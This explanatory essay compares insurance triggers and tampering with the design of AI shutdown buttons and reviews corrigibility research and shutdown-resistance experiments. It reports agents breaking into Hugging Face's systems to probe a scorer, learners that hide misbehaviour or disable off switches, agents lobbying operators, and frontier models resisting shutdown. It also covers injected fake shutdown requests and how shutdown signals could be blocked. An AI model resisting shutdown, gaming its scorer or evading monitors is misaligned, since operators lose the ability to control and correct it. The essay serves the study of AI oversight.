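Jamaica's recent hurricanes show how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has failed. In 2024 the country bought $150 million of cover through a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond earn a return on their money but lose some or all of it if a disaster meets the bond's terms. Jamaica's bond divided the country and the waters around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The bond would pay Jamaica if a storm crossed a box with its central pressure below that box's threshold.

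Hurricane Beryl crossed six boxes that July, but its pressure wasn't low enough in any of them (Insurance Journal, 2024). Jamaica got nothing from the bond, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. Meenan estimates in *Hurricane Beryl* that a path 15 km further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have released at least $45 million.

The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) said the episode raised grave questions about the bond's design. Meenan disagrees and denies that this was basis risk. Jamaica had bought the bond for disasters expected about once in 42 years, while Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, relative to the economy. That is a good answer, since a policy for rare disasters shouldn't pay for fairly common ones. Meenan also argues that Jamaica had enough money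 from other sources. This shows that the country planned well, but it has little bearing on whether the trigger matched the damage.

In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa triggered the same bond in full. According to the World Bank (2025), an outside firm calculated the result from the storm's path and pressure, as published by the US National Hurricane Center, and confirmed it nine days after landfall. The $150 million payout was still far from an indemnity. Melissa's damage exceeded half of Jamaica's annual output, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *US$1b bond raise reflects confidence, says Fayval Williams* (2026), so the payout would have covered less than 2% of the damage.

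Jamaica has since bought a replacement with $200 million of cover. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the chance of at least some payout at 3.86% a year, up from 2.34% for the old bond. A looser trigger misses fewer disasters, but investors charge for the extra risk.

A designer could tie shutdown to an outside measurement too, such as how much computing power an agent uses. That trigger would stop some agents doing harmless work that needs a lot of computing power. It would also miss any harm that takes little computing, such as emailing a customer's medical records to a stranger.

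### Needing two triggers

One way to reduce basis risk is to measure yields over a smaller area. The average cotton yield in a farmer's own village tracks her losses better than the district average does. But a few dozen farmers can lower a village average by neglecting their fields, so the moral hazard returns.

*Two Triggers Are Better Than One* (Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a contract for Malian cotton farmers that pays only if yields are low both in the village and in the wider area, whose yields no single village can do much to change. Because the village trigger screens out villages that had a good year, the insurer can set the wider trigger less strictly. At the same premium, the chance that a village with low yields goes unpaid falls from 45% with one trigger to 7% with two. Even so, only 16 of the 58 cooperatives offered the contract in its first year agreed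 to buy it.

Requiring two signals works differently for a shutdown button, because the agent may want to block the trigger as well as fire it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one signal, independently of the others.

| What it takes to shut the agent down | Chance it can cause a false shutdown | Chance it can block a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10% | 10% |
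| Both of two signals | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two signals | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three signals | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An insurer mostly fears false claims, so it is better off requiring both signals before it pays. A shutdown designer usually has more to fear from an agent that can't be stopped, and would do better to shut the agent down when either of two signals fires, or any two of three. These figures hold only if the signals are independent. If the same trick works on every signal, every row goes back to 10%.

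### Cake pans over rain gauges

Using several weather stations per grid square did not protect American rainfall insurance policies from tampering. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, describes how two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, and others working with them tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make the weather look drier than it was. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. The Colorado Sun reports that they had received about $3 million by the end of June 2017.

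Weather forecasters noticed storm clouds passing over gauges that recorded no rain. On New Year's Day 2017, a crew on a routine visit to Syracuse, Kansas, found that someone had cut the gauge's wires. Technicians filed more than a dozen repair reports that spring, including one about a cake pan covering the gauge in Springfield. The head of the regional weather office, who had never encountered tampering, at first suspected faulty equipment. Then Department of Agriculture investigators, who had seen warning signs in the insurance claims, got in touch, and the two agencies compared their findings.

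Investigators also had help from a former farmhand who had covered gauges himself. He demanded money from his old employer to keep quiet, and later became the whistleblower in a suit against both farmers. He said the scheme had been running since at least 2010, but he had a reason to exaggerate the fraud because he stood to receive a share of whatever the government recovered. Legal time limits kept prosecutors from pursuing the earlier years.

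Both farmers pleaded guilty. The court ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution and sentenced one to two months in prison and the other to six. They paid another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting anything beyond their guilty pleas. In total they paid about twice what they had taken. Leaving prison aside, the scheme would still have been worth trying for someone who cared only about money and thought the chance of getting caught was below about 47%.

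These farmers raised cattle and grew fodder, so they needed rain. But like the ice-rink owner who heats a thermometer, they could collect a payout without suffering the loss, because covering the gauge with a cake pan didn't keep rain off the grass. As with the thermometer at the Paris airport, basing the payout on an event no one could control shifted the temptation to tampering with the instrument that measured it.

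AI agents have also targeted an instrument, in this case an automated scorer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an OpenAI test from July 2026, run with reduced safeguards, in which the scorer graded about 1,200 agents on their hacking skills. The agents reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before knowing its source. Its staff were good witnesses because, like the weather technicians, they were looking after their own equipment for their own reasons.

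### Learners that leave interruptions out

One approach is to guard the instrument. Another is to build an agent that gains nothing from tampering, even though people can interrupt it whenever they like.

Many agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and come to favour those that bring more reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), show how interruptions can distort this learning. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, though its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

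The solution has two parts. First, when someone presses the button, the robot follows substitute instructions, such as "stand still", instead of its own choices. The robot records the interruption as an action it took, and the task stays the same. Second, the robot has to learn by a rule that doesn't lower the value it assigns to its earlier decisions because of the substituted actions.

Q-learning, a standard method, already has such a rule. It keeps a table of values, one for each action in each situation. After an action that earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, it moves the value of that action towards

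*r* + γ × (highest value of any action available in *s′*),

where γ discounts the future. A similar method called Sarsa uses

*r* + γ × (value of the action actually taken in *s′*).

Suppose operators make the robot stand still at the warehouse door half the time. Going out from there is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns walking to the door a value of 1, because the best action there is to go out. Sarsa averages in the forced stops and assigns it 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from sorting. If the robot could jam the operators' signal for a 0.1 reduction in reward, jamming would raise the value of the trip from 0.5 to 0.9 under Sarsa. Under Q-learning, it would lower the value from 1 to 0.9, so the robot would leave the signal alone.

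Orseau and Armstrong also give a corrected version of Sarsa. After an interruption, it updates its table with an action the robot's own policy would have chosen, rather than the forced one.

Whether a learning method is safe depends on whether the actions forced on the agent enter the method's calculations. The method need not be "off-policy" like Q-learning, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a version of Sarsa that learns only about its own current policy can ignore interruptions just as well. Forced actions always enter the calculations of methods that judge a whole policy by the total reward it collects, such as evolution strategies, which try out many variants and build on the best. Those methods give an agent a reason to hide from its overseers or disable its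 off switch.

Policy gradient methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they are also unsafe as they stand, though a simple change sometimes fixes them. This limitation is serious because the family includes PPO, which trained some of the DReST agents, and many of the methods companies use to train language models.

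### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning needs a finite world in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover accidents that nobody can undo. The agent also has to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it can't do if it is always stopped at the same point, such as a door, and never finds out what happens beyond it.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some presses at first. The chance that a press works rises towards 1, and one schedule that satisfies the proof is

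1 − *c*/log *t*,

where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* at 1, the button would work about 86% of the time after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows down exploration. Few people would accept a 7% failure rate in the emergency stop of a real robot. Designers can avoid the problem by finishing the training first and adding a fully reliable button afterwards, but then the agent can't go on learning while it works.

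How the stop takes effect also matters. If pressing the stop button ends the run with no further reward, the press becomes part of the task, and even a Q-learning agent can learn to avoid it. The operators instead have to override the agent's actions, and the learning process has to treat the substituted actions as the agent's own.

A safely interruptible agent ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Like an agent with the correction term, it would order fish for an afternoon when it won't be running. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It should put its work in order beforehand, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. Langlois and Everitt add that damage causes the same problem. If a robot's arm breaks and no longer does what the robot chooses, the learning rule treats the break like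 an interruption, so the robot doesn't learn to protect its arm.

### Why the button can't ignore the agent

Index insurance works for farmers because drought comes from outside the farm, whereas a shutdown button guards against a danger that comes from the agent itself. If the trigger were as independent of the agent as rainfall is of a farmer, like a timer or a coin toss, it would stop good and bad agents equally often.

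Suppose operators press the button 90% of the time when they see an agent misbehave and 5% of the time when they don't. This difference of 85 percentage points makes the button useful, but it also gives a misbehaving agent a reason to hide what it does. If continuing to run is worth 80 units more to the agent than being shut down, hiding is worth 0.85 × 80 = 68 units. Making the button less responsive to observed misbehavior would reduce both the agent's incentive to hide and the button's usefulness, and both would disappear if the difference fell to zero.

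Perez argues that legal rules about stopping AI systems also have to settle what evidence justifies a stop, and that discussions of kill switches usually skip this question. Knowing when to stop an AI agent takes much more information than knowing when to stop an escalator.

A responsive button can also give an agent a reason to accept it, as with Thorstad's agent that takes a warning seriously. Suppose an agent wants to help its operators and thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to them. Going ahead is worth 0 on average. If the operators know which it is and stop the bad plan, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. If they pressed the button at random, the presses would carry no information about the plan, and leaving the button alone would be worth 0, the same as going ahead.

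Designers might try to make presses of the shutdown button independent of the agent's behaviour during training only. They could stop the agent at random moments until it learns that there is no point in influencing its operators. But a capable agent would later see real operators reach for the button after its mistakes, and its training would not have taught it how to treat a button whose use depends on its behaviour.

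Safe interruptibility does better here, because it lets people press the button for any reason and keeps the presses from affecting what the agent learns. But it covers only the interruptions themselves. Operators who catch a robot misbehaving may also lock a door or take away its tools, and a Q-learning agent learns from those changes as it does from any others, so it can still learn to misbehave only when nobody is watching. A language model can also predict a shutdown it has never experienced, using what people have written about shutdowns, and plan around it.

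### When a failure counts as a safe stop

Even if nobody tampers with a measurement, a contract based on a wrong interpretation of it can reward the wrong agent. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies insurance for companies whose AI agents might do expensive damage. Whenever an agent asks to do something risky, such as issuing a refund, the insurer's software calculates a toll, which the company pays if the action goes ahead. The software can also block the action and replace it with a safe default agreed in advance.

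Some models garble their requests so badly that the software can't read them. Nothing then happens, and a careless contract would record a safe outcome and charge no toll. Let *V* be the value of a successful action to the company, μ the average toll, and *C* what a failed request costs the company in delay and lost work. A success brings in *V* − μ and a failure costs *C*, so the company gains from a less reliable model whenever

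μ > *V* + *C*.

Chen tests this with tolls and failure rates from earlier experiments. One model, Kimi-K2.5, garbled all its requests in a tiny pilot and about 36% in a larger test, while three others garbled none. The average toll was about $7,131. If a successful action is worth $1,350, each success loses the company about $5,781 after the toll, while a failure is assumed to cost only $500. A model that fails 36% of the time then loses about $3,900 per request, less than a perfectly reliable one would. Chen proposes passing each garbled request to a person and charging the company a fee. In this example, a fee of about $5,282 removes the advantage of failing.

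The example is less alarming than it looks, because the result depends as much on an overpriced toll as on the miscounted failures. Chen had to assume the values of success and failure, and the toll was about five times the damage a harmful action did. If the toll matched that damage, at roughly $1,350, a success would break even and a failure would still cost $500, so the company would want the reliable model. A company facing the higher toll could also choose not to use an agent.

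However, developers could easily repeat the bookkeeping error with shutdown. If they score every agent that goes quiet as one that stopped when told, an agent that crashes halfway through a difficult job gets the same credit as one that obeyed. Training on those scores could favour agents that crash. If the agent also receives a payout for shutdown, it can collect by producing gibberish until someone gives up on it. Developers should record crashes as a separate outcome and penalise them by the same amount whether or not anyone has asked the agent to stop. An agent could still avoid a penalty for unreadable output by sending readable requests that are wrong.

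## Who keeps the shutdown mechanism working?

An agent that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism, or to build machines that stop when it does. Insurers face a similar problem with owners who neglect their sprinklers, so they make upkeep a condition of cover. Several shutdown designs also add a duty of upkeep, which must be ranked against the agent's other goals. If the agent can trade upkeep off against those goals, it will neglect upkeep whenever something else matters more, but if upkeep always comes first, it can use up all the agent's time.

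### A promise to keep the sprinklers on

Commercial policies often set rules about alarms, fire protection, stock storage and inspections, according to Get Indemnity's broker guide, *The Insurance Act 2015*. These safeguard conditions specify which precautions an owner must take, while a deductible also gives her a reason to take care but lets her decide how.

In English law, the strictest condition is a warranty, a promise that the policyholder will do something or that something is true. For centuries, breaking a warranty permanently ended the insurer's liability. Suppose an owner promised to keep her sprinklers working but switched them off for one day in March. If the building burned down in June, the insurer owed her nothing, even if the sprinklers had worked ever since. It also owed her nothing for a flood. Gurses (2018) calls some of the consequences draconian.

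The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* abolished this rule. A breach now suspends the cover until the policyholder fixes the breach. The insurer also can't rely on a breach that didn't affect the risk of the loss that occurred.

| What happens | Old rule | Under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fire while the sprinklers are off | No payment | No payment |
| Fire after she turns them back on | No payment | Payment |
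| Flood while the sprinklers are off | No payment | Payment |

A policyholder who misses a deadline may still be able to remedy the breach. The law firm CMS gives the example of an owner who fits a burglar alarm after the date her policy requires. Once the alarm is fitted, the risk of theft is the one the insurer originally agreed to cover.

An insurer can also make a precaution a "condition precedent", which lets it refuse one claim while the policy continues. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that if the clause turns out to be only an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages. Damages are of little use, since the breach itself rarely costs the insurer much.

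The old rule gave an owner who had broken her policy's terms once a strong reason to hide it, because no repair could restore her cover. Under the new rule, she benefits from making the repair the same day.

There is little direct evidence that safeguard conditions reduce losses. Working sprinklers limit fires whether or not an insurer requires them, so their benefits don't show that the condition kept them working. Owners who accept strict conditions may also already be more careful. The closest evidence is that people take more care when they bear more of a loss, and an owner who breaches a condition may bear all of it. But this can only affect owners who know about the clause. The 2015 reform offers a possible test because it softened the penalty for a breach. If fear of losing cover had kept sprinklers working, they should have been out of order more often after the reform.

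### Saving the cargo

Marine insurance adds a duty that begins when something goes wrong. The *Marine Insurance Act, 1906* requires the policyholder to take reasonable measures to avert or minimise a loss. If water gets into a ship's hold, the owner of a cargo of coffee should have the dry sacks moved, even though her insurer would pay for them if they were ruined. Under a "suing and labouring" clause, the insurer repays what she properly spends on this, even if it has already paid for a total loss. This is fair because her efforts mostly save the insurer money.

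According to i-law's *Marine Cargo Insurance*, an accident triggers this duty. Before then, the cargo owner has no general duty of due diligence unless the policy imposes one.

An agent with a correction term is in much the same position. Before somebody presses the shutdown button, it makes no effort to prepare for shutdown. After the press, it follows *U_S*, the utility function that rewards shutting down, and tries to stop its work safely, but by then its machines may no longer respond to its commands.

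Even the agent's duty after someone presses the shutdown button is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it had begun could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Forklifts that won't stop

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least tell its programmers, and to build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands. Their Theorem 6 shows that the correction term gives the agent no reason to do any of this if it would interfere even slightly with the agent's normal work.

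The theorem compares two actions. One is better by ε for normal work, and the other is better by δ after the shutdown button is pressed. The agent always chooses the first, however small ε is and however large δ is.

Suppose the warehouse agent has to write software for a fleet of forklifts. It can spend an hour making them respond to the shutdown button, but this lowers the value of its normal work from 100 to 99. If it skips that hour and somebody presses the button, the forklifts will keep driving, an outcome worth −1,000 under *U_S*.

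| | Forklifts that stop | Forklifts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

Because the correction term subtracts the expected shutdown utility, a score of −1,000 adds 1,000 to it, and the agent gets full compensation for the harm its own forklifts do. The agent comes out 1 ahead whether or not anyone presses the button. Raising the penalty to a million wouldn't help, because the correction term would grow by the same amount. An insurer would have the same problem if it paid for all the extra damage an owner caused by switching off her sprinklers.

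Soares and colleagues point out that this follows from their own requirement that, before a press, the agent behave exactly as its normal utility function dictates. That function ranks 100 above 99. They consider this flaw harder to fix than the agent's tendency to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck.

### Making upkeep part of the job

The obvious fix is to move upkeep out of the part of the utility function that the correction term cancels. Koen Holtman does this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later press a button to end petrol production, after which the agent loses 2 for each petrol car.

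In one test, something will disable the electric production line at step 10. The agent can prevent this at step 3 by making one car fewer. Holtman compares three agents:

- An agent without a correction term saves the electric line, but it also lobbies people to press the button later.
- An agent with a correction term doesn't lobby, but it won't give up one car to save the line. After step 10 it stands idle.
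- An agent with a correction term and an upkeep penalty saves the line and doesn't lobby.

The upkeep penalty subtracts 10,000 from the agent's normal reward whenever the factory is in such poor condition that an agent following the after-press rules could expect to earn less than 5. Because the penalty is part of the normal reward, the correction term no longer cancels it. In the forklift example, a 10,000 penalty for forklifts that don't stop would lower their value to −9,900 with or without a press, so the agent would spend the hour.

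The upkeep penalty works like a warranty under the 2015 Act. It applies at each step until the agent fixes the problem, so the agent still has a reason to make repairs after a lapse. But a designer has to be stricter than the Act, which lets an insurer rely on a breach only when it could have affected a loss that actually happened. The upkeep penalty has to apply even if the shutdown button is never pressed, because an agent with a correction term plans as though it won't be, and would ignore a penalty that applied only after a press.

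Holtman also tried paying the agent only 90% of the correction term, which is like making a policyholder bear a tenth of her loss. When this agent could build a second petrol line, it chose one that would stop on command. But it again stood to lose from the button press, so it also lobbied to delay the press.

Holtman proves that the agent with the full correction term and the upkeep penalty acts on its normal goals before the button is pressed and on its shutdown goals afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, and that the rest of the world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has. It therefore does not cover what Holtman calls the Unstoppable Weasel, which gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring.

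The guarantee is weaker for helpers. A second agent that makes only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the rules that apply after the button press count only whole cars. Holtman expects capable agents to keep control of their helpers anyway, since their plans may change. That is plausible, but in this example an agent that can stop its helper has no reason to do so when people press the button.

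### Conditions that every plan must meet

Instead of penalising poor upkeep, a designer can rule it out. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define a standard called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

1. **Obedience:** whenever the person asks for shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
2. **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping would be better than letting the agent continue.
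3. **Caution:** on average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral starting point.

Obedience rules out the forklifts that don't stop. Vigilance requires upkeep of the operators' attention as well as the button, since a working button is useless if the agent has made the operators inattentive. Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable, for example by running a town's electricity in a way that nobody else could take over.

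Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the person no worse off, on average, than the neutral point. They also prove that obedience and vigilance protect a person who changes their mind about what the agent should do, provided the person stays vigilant. The conditions still permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the good outweighed the harm.

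Carey and Everitt's algorithm discards every plan that fails a condition and picks the most rewarding plan that remains. If at least one plan passes, the result is shutdown instructable. But checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what the person values, and they acknowledge that a designer who knew this could build an agent to pursue those values instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or favouring plans with small, reversible effects.

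The conditions also require certainty, so a stop signal that works 99.99% of the time fails the test for obedience. In a real warehouse, every plan might fail that test. The designer would then have to accept some chance that the signal won't work, and decide how much work the agent should give up to reduce that chance.

### Giving shutdown a veto

Wentworth and Lorell's blog post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* splits the agent into two subagents that must agree on each action. The work subagent pursues the normal utility function, *U_N*, and plans as though nothing could cause the shutdown button to be pressed, while the shutdown subagent pursues the shutdown utility function, *U_S*, and plans as though nothing could prevent the press. If they disagree, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

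The shutdown subagent would veto the forklifts that don't stop, because it expects the button to be pressed and would lose 1,000. The work subagent has to offer a plan that the shutdown subagent likes at least as well as the default, so they can settle on the other forklifts. According to the post, they would also agree that whichever subagent is right about the button will take control, because each is sure of its own prediction.

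If the bargaining works, the proposal protects the agent's ability to shut down and keeps it from creating helpers that won't shut down. But it doesn't protect the button itself. The shutdown subagent believes the button will be pressed even if somebody removes it, so it wouldn't veto the removal, as the post's discussion confirms. The work subagent gains nothing from removing the button, but it won't repair it either. The post adds that the agent wouldn't particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect.

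The argument is informal and assumes that the subagents negotiate honestly. One commenter points out that a subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a bigger share. Another worries that the shutdown subagent might veto a project that loses 1 now and earns 10 at every later step, because it expects no later steps. The reply is that this depends on the value *U_S* assigns to the project, so whoever writes *U_S* must solve much of the problem. If *U_S* assigned doing nothing as high a value as anything else, the shutdown subagent could veto every plan.

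### Ranking the agent's duties

A simpler approach is to make obeying the shutdown button more important than anything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) first considers a fixed bonus for following the operators' shutdown instructions. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each job is worth up to 30. An agent with three jobs left can gain at most 90 by ignoring a shutdown command, so it obeys. With four jobs left, it might gain 120, so it ignores the command.

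The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of jobs. An infinite bonus would be large enough for any number of jobs, but infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 10, so the agent could no longer tell a good job from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares how well two options comply with the command and considers the work only if they tie. They prove that such an agent neither blocks a shutdown its operators want nor causes one they don't want, however many jobs it has. The result assumes that the agent knows what its operators want, and that preferences about shutdown don't depend on the job.

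They rank only the response to the command. They say putting shutdown first is manageable because the instruction is clear and other safeguards can deal with the consequences, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. Somebody still has to maintain those safeguards.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five values for an agent, from highest to lowest priority: waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its job. The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five, but the weights are far enough apart that doing its job shouldn't outweigh the other four.

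This is possible because the job's score has an upper limit, which Nayebi calls *B*. The weight on avoiding irreversible effects has to be more than 2*B*/|*c*| times the weight on the job, where *c* is the smallest penalty the agent has to respect. If *B* is 100 and *c* is −0.01, the weight has to be more than 20,000 times as large. As the harms get smaller, the weight has to rise without limit. Nayebi's February 2026 version suggests rounding small effects up or ignoring those below a threshold. But if the agent rounds up, a scratch on the floor could block useful work, and if it ignores small effects, they could add up.

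Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, the agent waits for approval, leaves the switch as it is and tells the truth. A second theorem covers agents that act many times and create other agents, and it puts an upper bound on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its values imperfectly. The theorem defines new agents as inheriting the five values, so the designer has to make sure that they do in practice.

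As stated, the second theorem's assumptions hold only for a very impatient agent. Let γ be how much the agent values a reward one step away, as a fraction of how much it values the same reward now. The theorem requires a safety margin greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The margin can't be larger than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and less than a quarter of the sum. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. Such an agent would plan poorly, because it would rather fill one order now than nine in the next step.

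Nayebi's rule for the off switch also discourages some repairs. The 2026 version compares the chance that the switch will work after the agent's action with the chance if the agent did nothing, and penalises any difference. If the switch is broken and nobody else will fix it, repairing it brings the same penalty as breaking a working one. The 2025 version compares the result with the switch's present state, which gives the agent a reason to stop a working switch from failing but still penalises repairing a broken one. In both versions an empty message counts as truthful, so the agent needn't mention that the switch is broken.

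Nayebi penalises improvements so that the agent preserves access to the switch without trying to maximise it, since an agent that always sought better access would never finish.

### How much upkeep is enough?

Suppose the warehouse agent can keep checking its forklifts' stop signal. The signal has a 1% chance of failing, and each check halves that chance but takes as long as filling 10 orders. If a reliable signal has absolute priority, the agent keeps checking and never fills an order. Soares and colleagues warn in a footnote of an agent that is told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" and uses valuable resources to verify it again and again. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with a strict rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that put the rule first might refuse to drive.

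Now suppose a failed signal counts as a loss of 10,000 orders. The first check is worth 50 orders, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The fourth is worth only 6.25, so the agent stops after three and starts filling orders. But it would also disconnect the signal if that let it fill another 10,000 orders.

In Holtman's simulations, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against setting the penalty too high, because the agent might then build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. A high penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail. Someone could get two cars from it by threatening to change its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very believable.

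Marine law avoids both extremes by requiring only reasonable measures, but a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, while an agent needs to know beforehand. A designer could copy warranties that name a task rather than a result. For example, the agent could have to test each forklift's stop signal every morning and report any failure. Even if this took priority over all other work, it might take only twenty minutes, and the agent would have no reason to keep testing afterwards or to pay a blackmailer. The test would miss faults that nobody had thought of, though, and an agent that both runs the test and reports the result could skip the test. Operators would still need to stop a few forklifts themselves, at times the agent can't predict.

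## Do incentives explain how today's AI systems treat shutdown?

Incentives partly explain how today's AI systems treat shutdown. Nobody has calculated a payout for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, but in some experiments they resist shutdown more often when they would lose more by stopping. The wording of the request also matters, and in the simplest tests a clear instruction removes almost all resistance. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a model that resists has a stake in finishing its task or has misread what people want.

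### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

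An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers also told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted more when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, than when it appeared in the user's message. Incentives can't easily explain this, because moving the instruction doesn't change what a model would lose by stopping. But *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that in an early version of the experiment, models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them they would never run again. Incentives could explain that result, because the added statement changed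 what the models stood to lose.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons not to conclude that they would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe:

1. The maths problems put nobody at risk.
2. A single study of a single task can't support a broad conclusion.
3. Most of the trouble came from one model, Grok 4.
4. Clearer instructions can remove the effect.

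Later experiments cover many more tasks, which weakens his second reason. His first reason still holds, because none of these experiments tests a model whose work would cause the kind of catastrophe he has in mind.

### Clearer instructions

Thorstad's fourth reason comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind. After the first results came out, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built their own version of the maths test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Under their stricter measure, a model complied only if it had information that requesting the next problem would shut it down and still requested it at once. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

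| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it has finished the task | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which instruction came first. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

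These results fit the other reading too. A model that has already submitted its answers faces no conflict between instructions, but it also loses nothing by stopping, so the gap in the earlier formula between running on and shutting down has closed. A clear order could also close that gap. If a model's goal is to do what the user wants, telling it that shutdown comes first makes stopping worth at least as much as finishing. And because compliance with a very clear order had already reached 100%, the threat of being wiped could have had a visible effect only by overriding that order.

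One commenter on the post argues that the models followed exactly the reasoning theorists had predicted, which is that a shutdown would stop the task and so should be avoided. On this view, the clear order outweighed that reasoning but didn't remove it. The reply is that a goal that comes from the prompt and can be overridden by another sentence there is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. The difference is real, but it helps only when operators have thought of the right sentence beforehand.

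### Requests that a model can check

A model that ignores a shutdown request may just be careful, since the request could come from an intruder rather than the agent's operator. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore let models check a digital signature on the request. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and noted how a model responded.

The recordings came from three datasets: bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and real conversations between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each dataset, with six kinds of request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid fake shutdown requests in files the agent had to read.

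| Model | Refused: bug fixes | Refused: command line | Refused: conversations | Refused: command line, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
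| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

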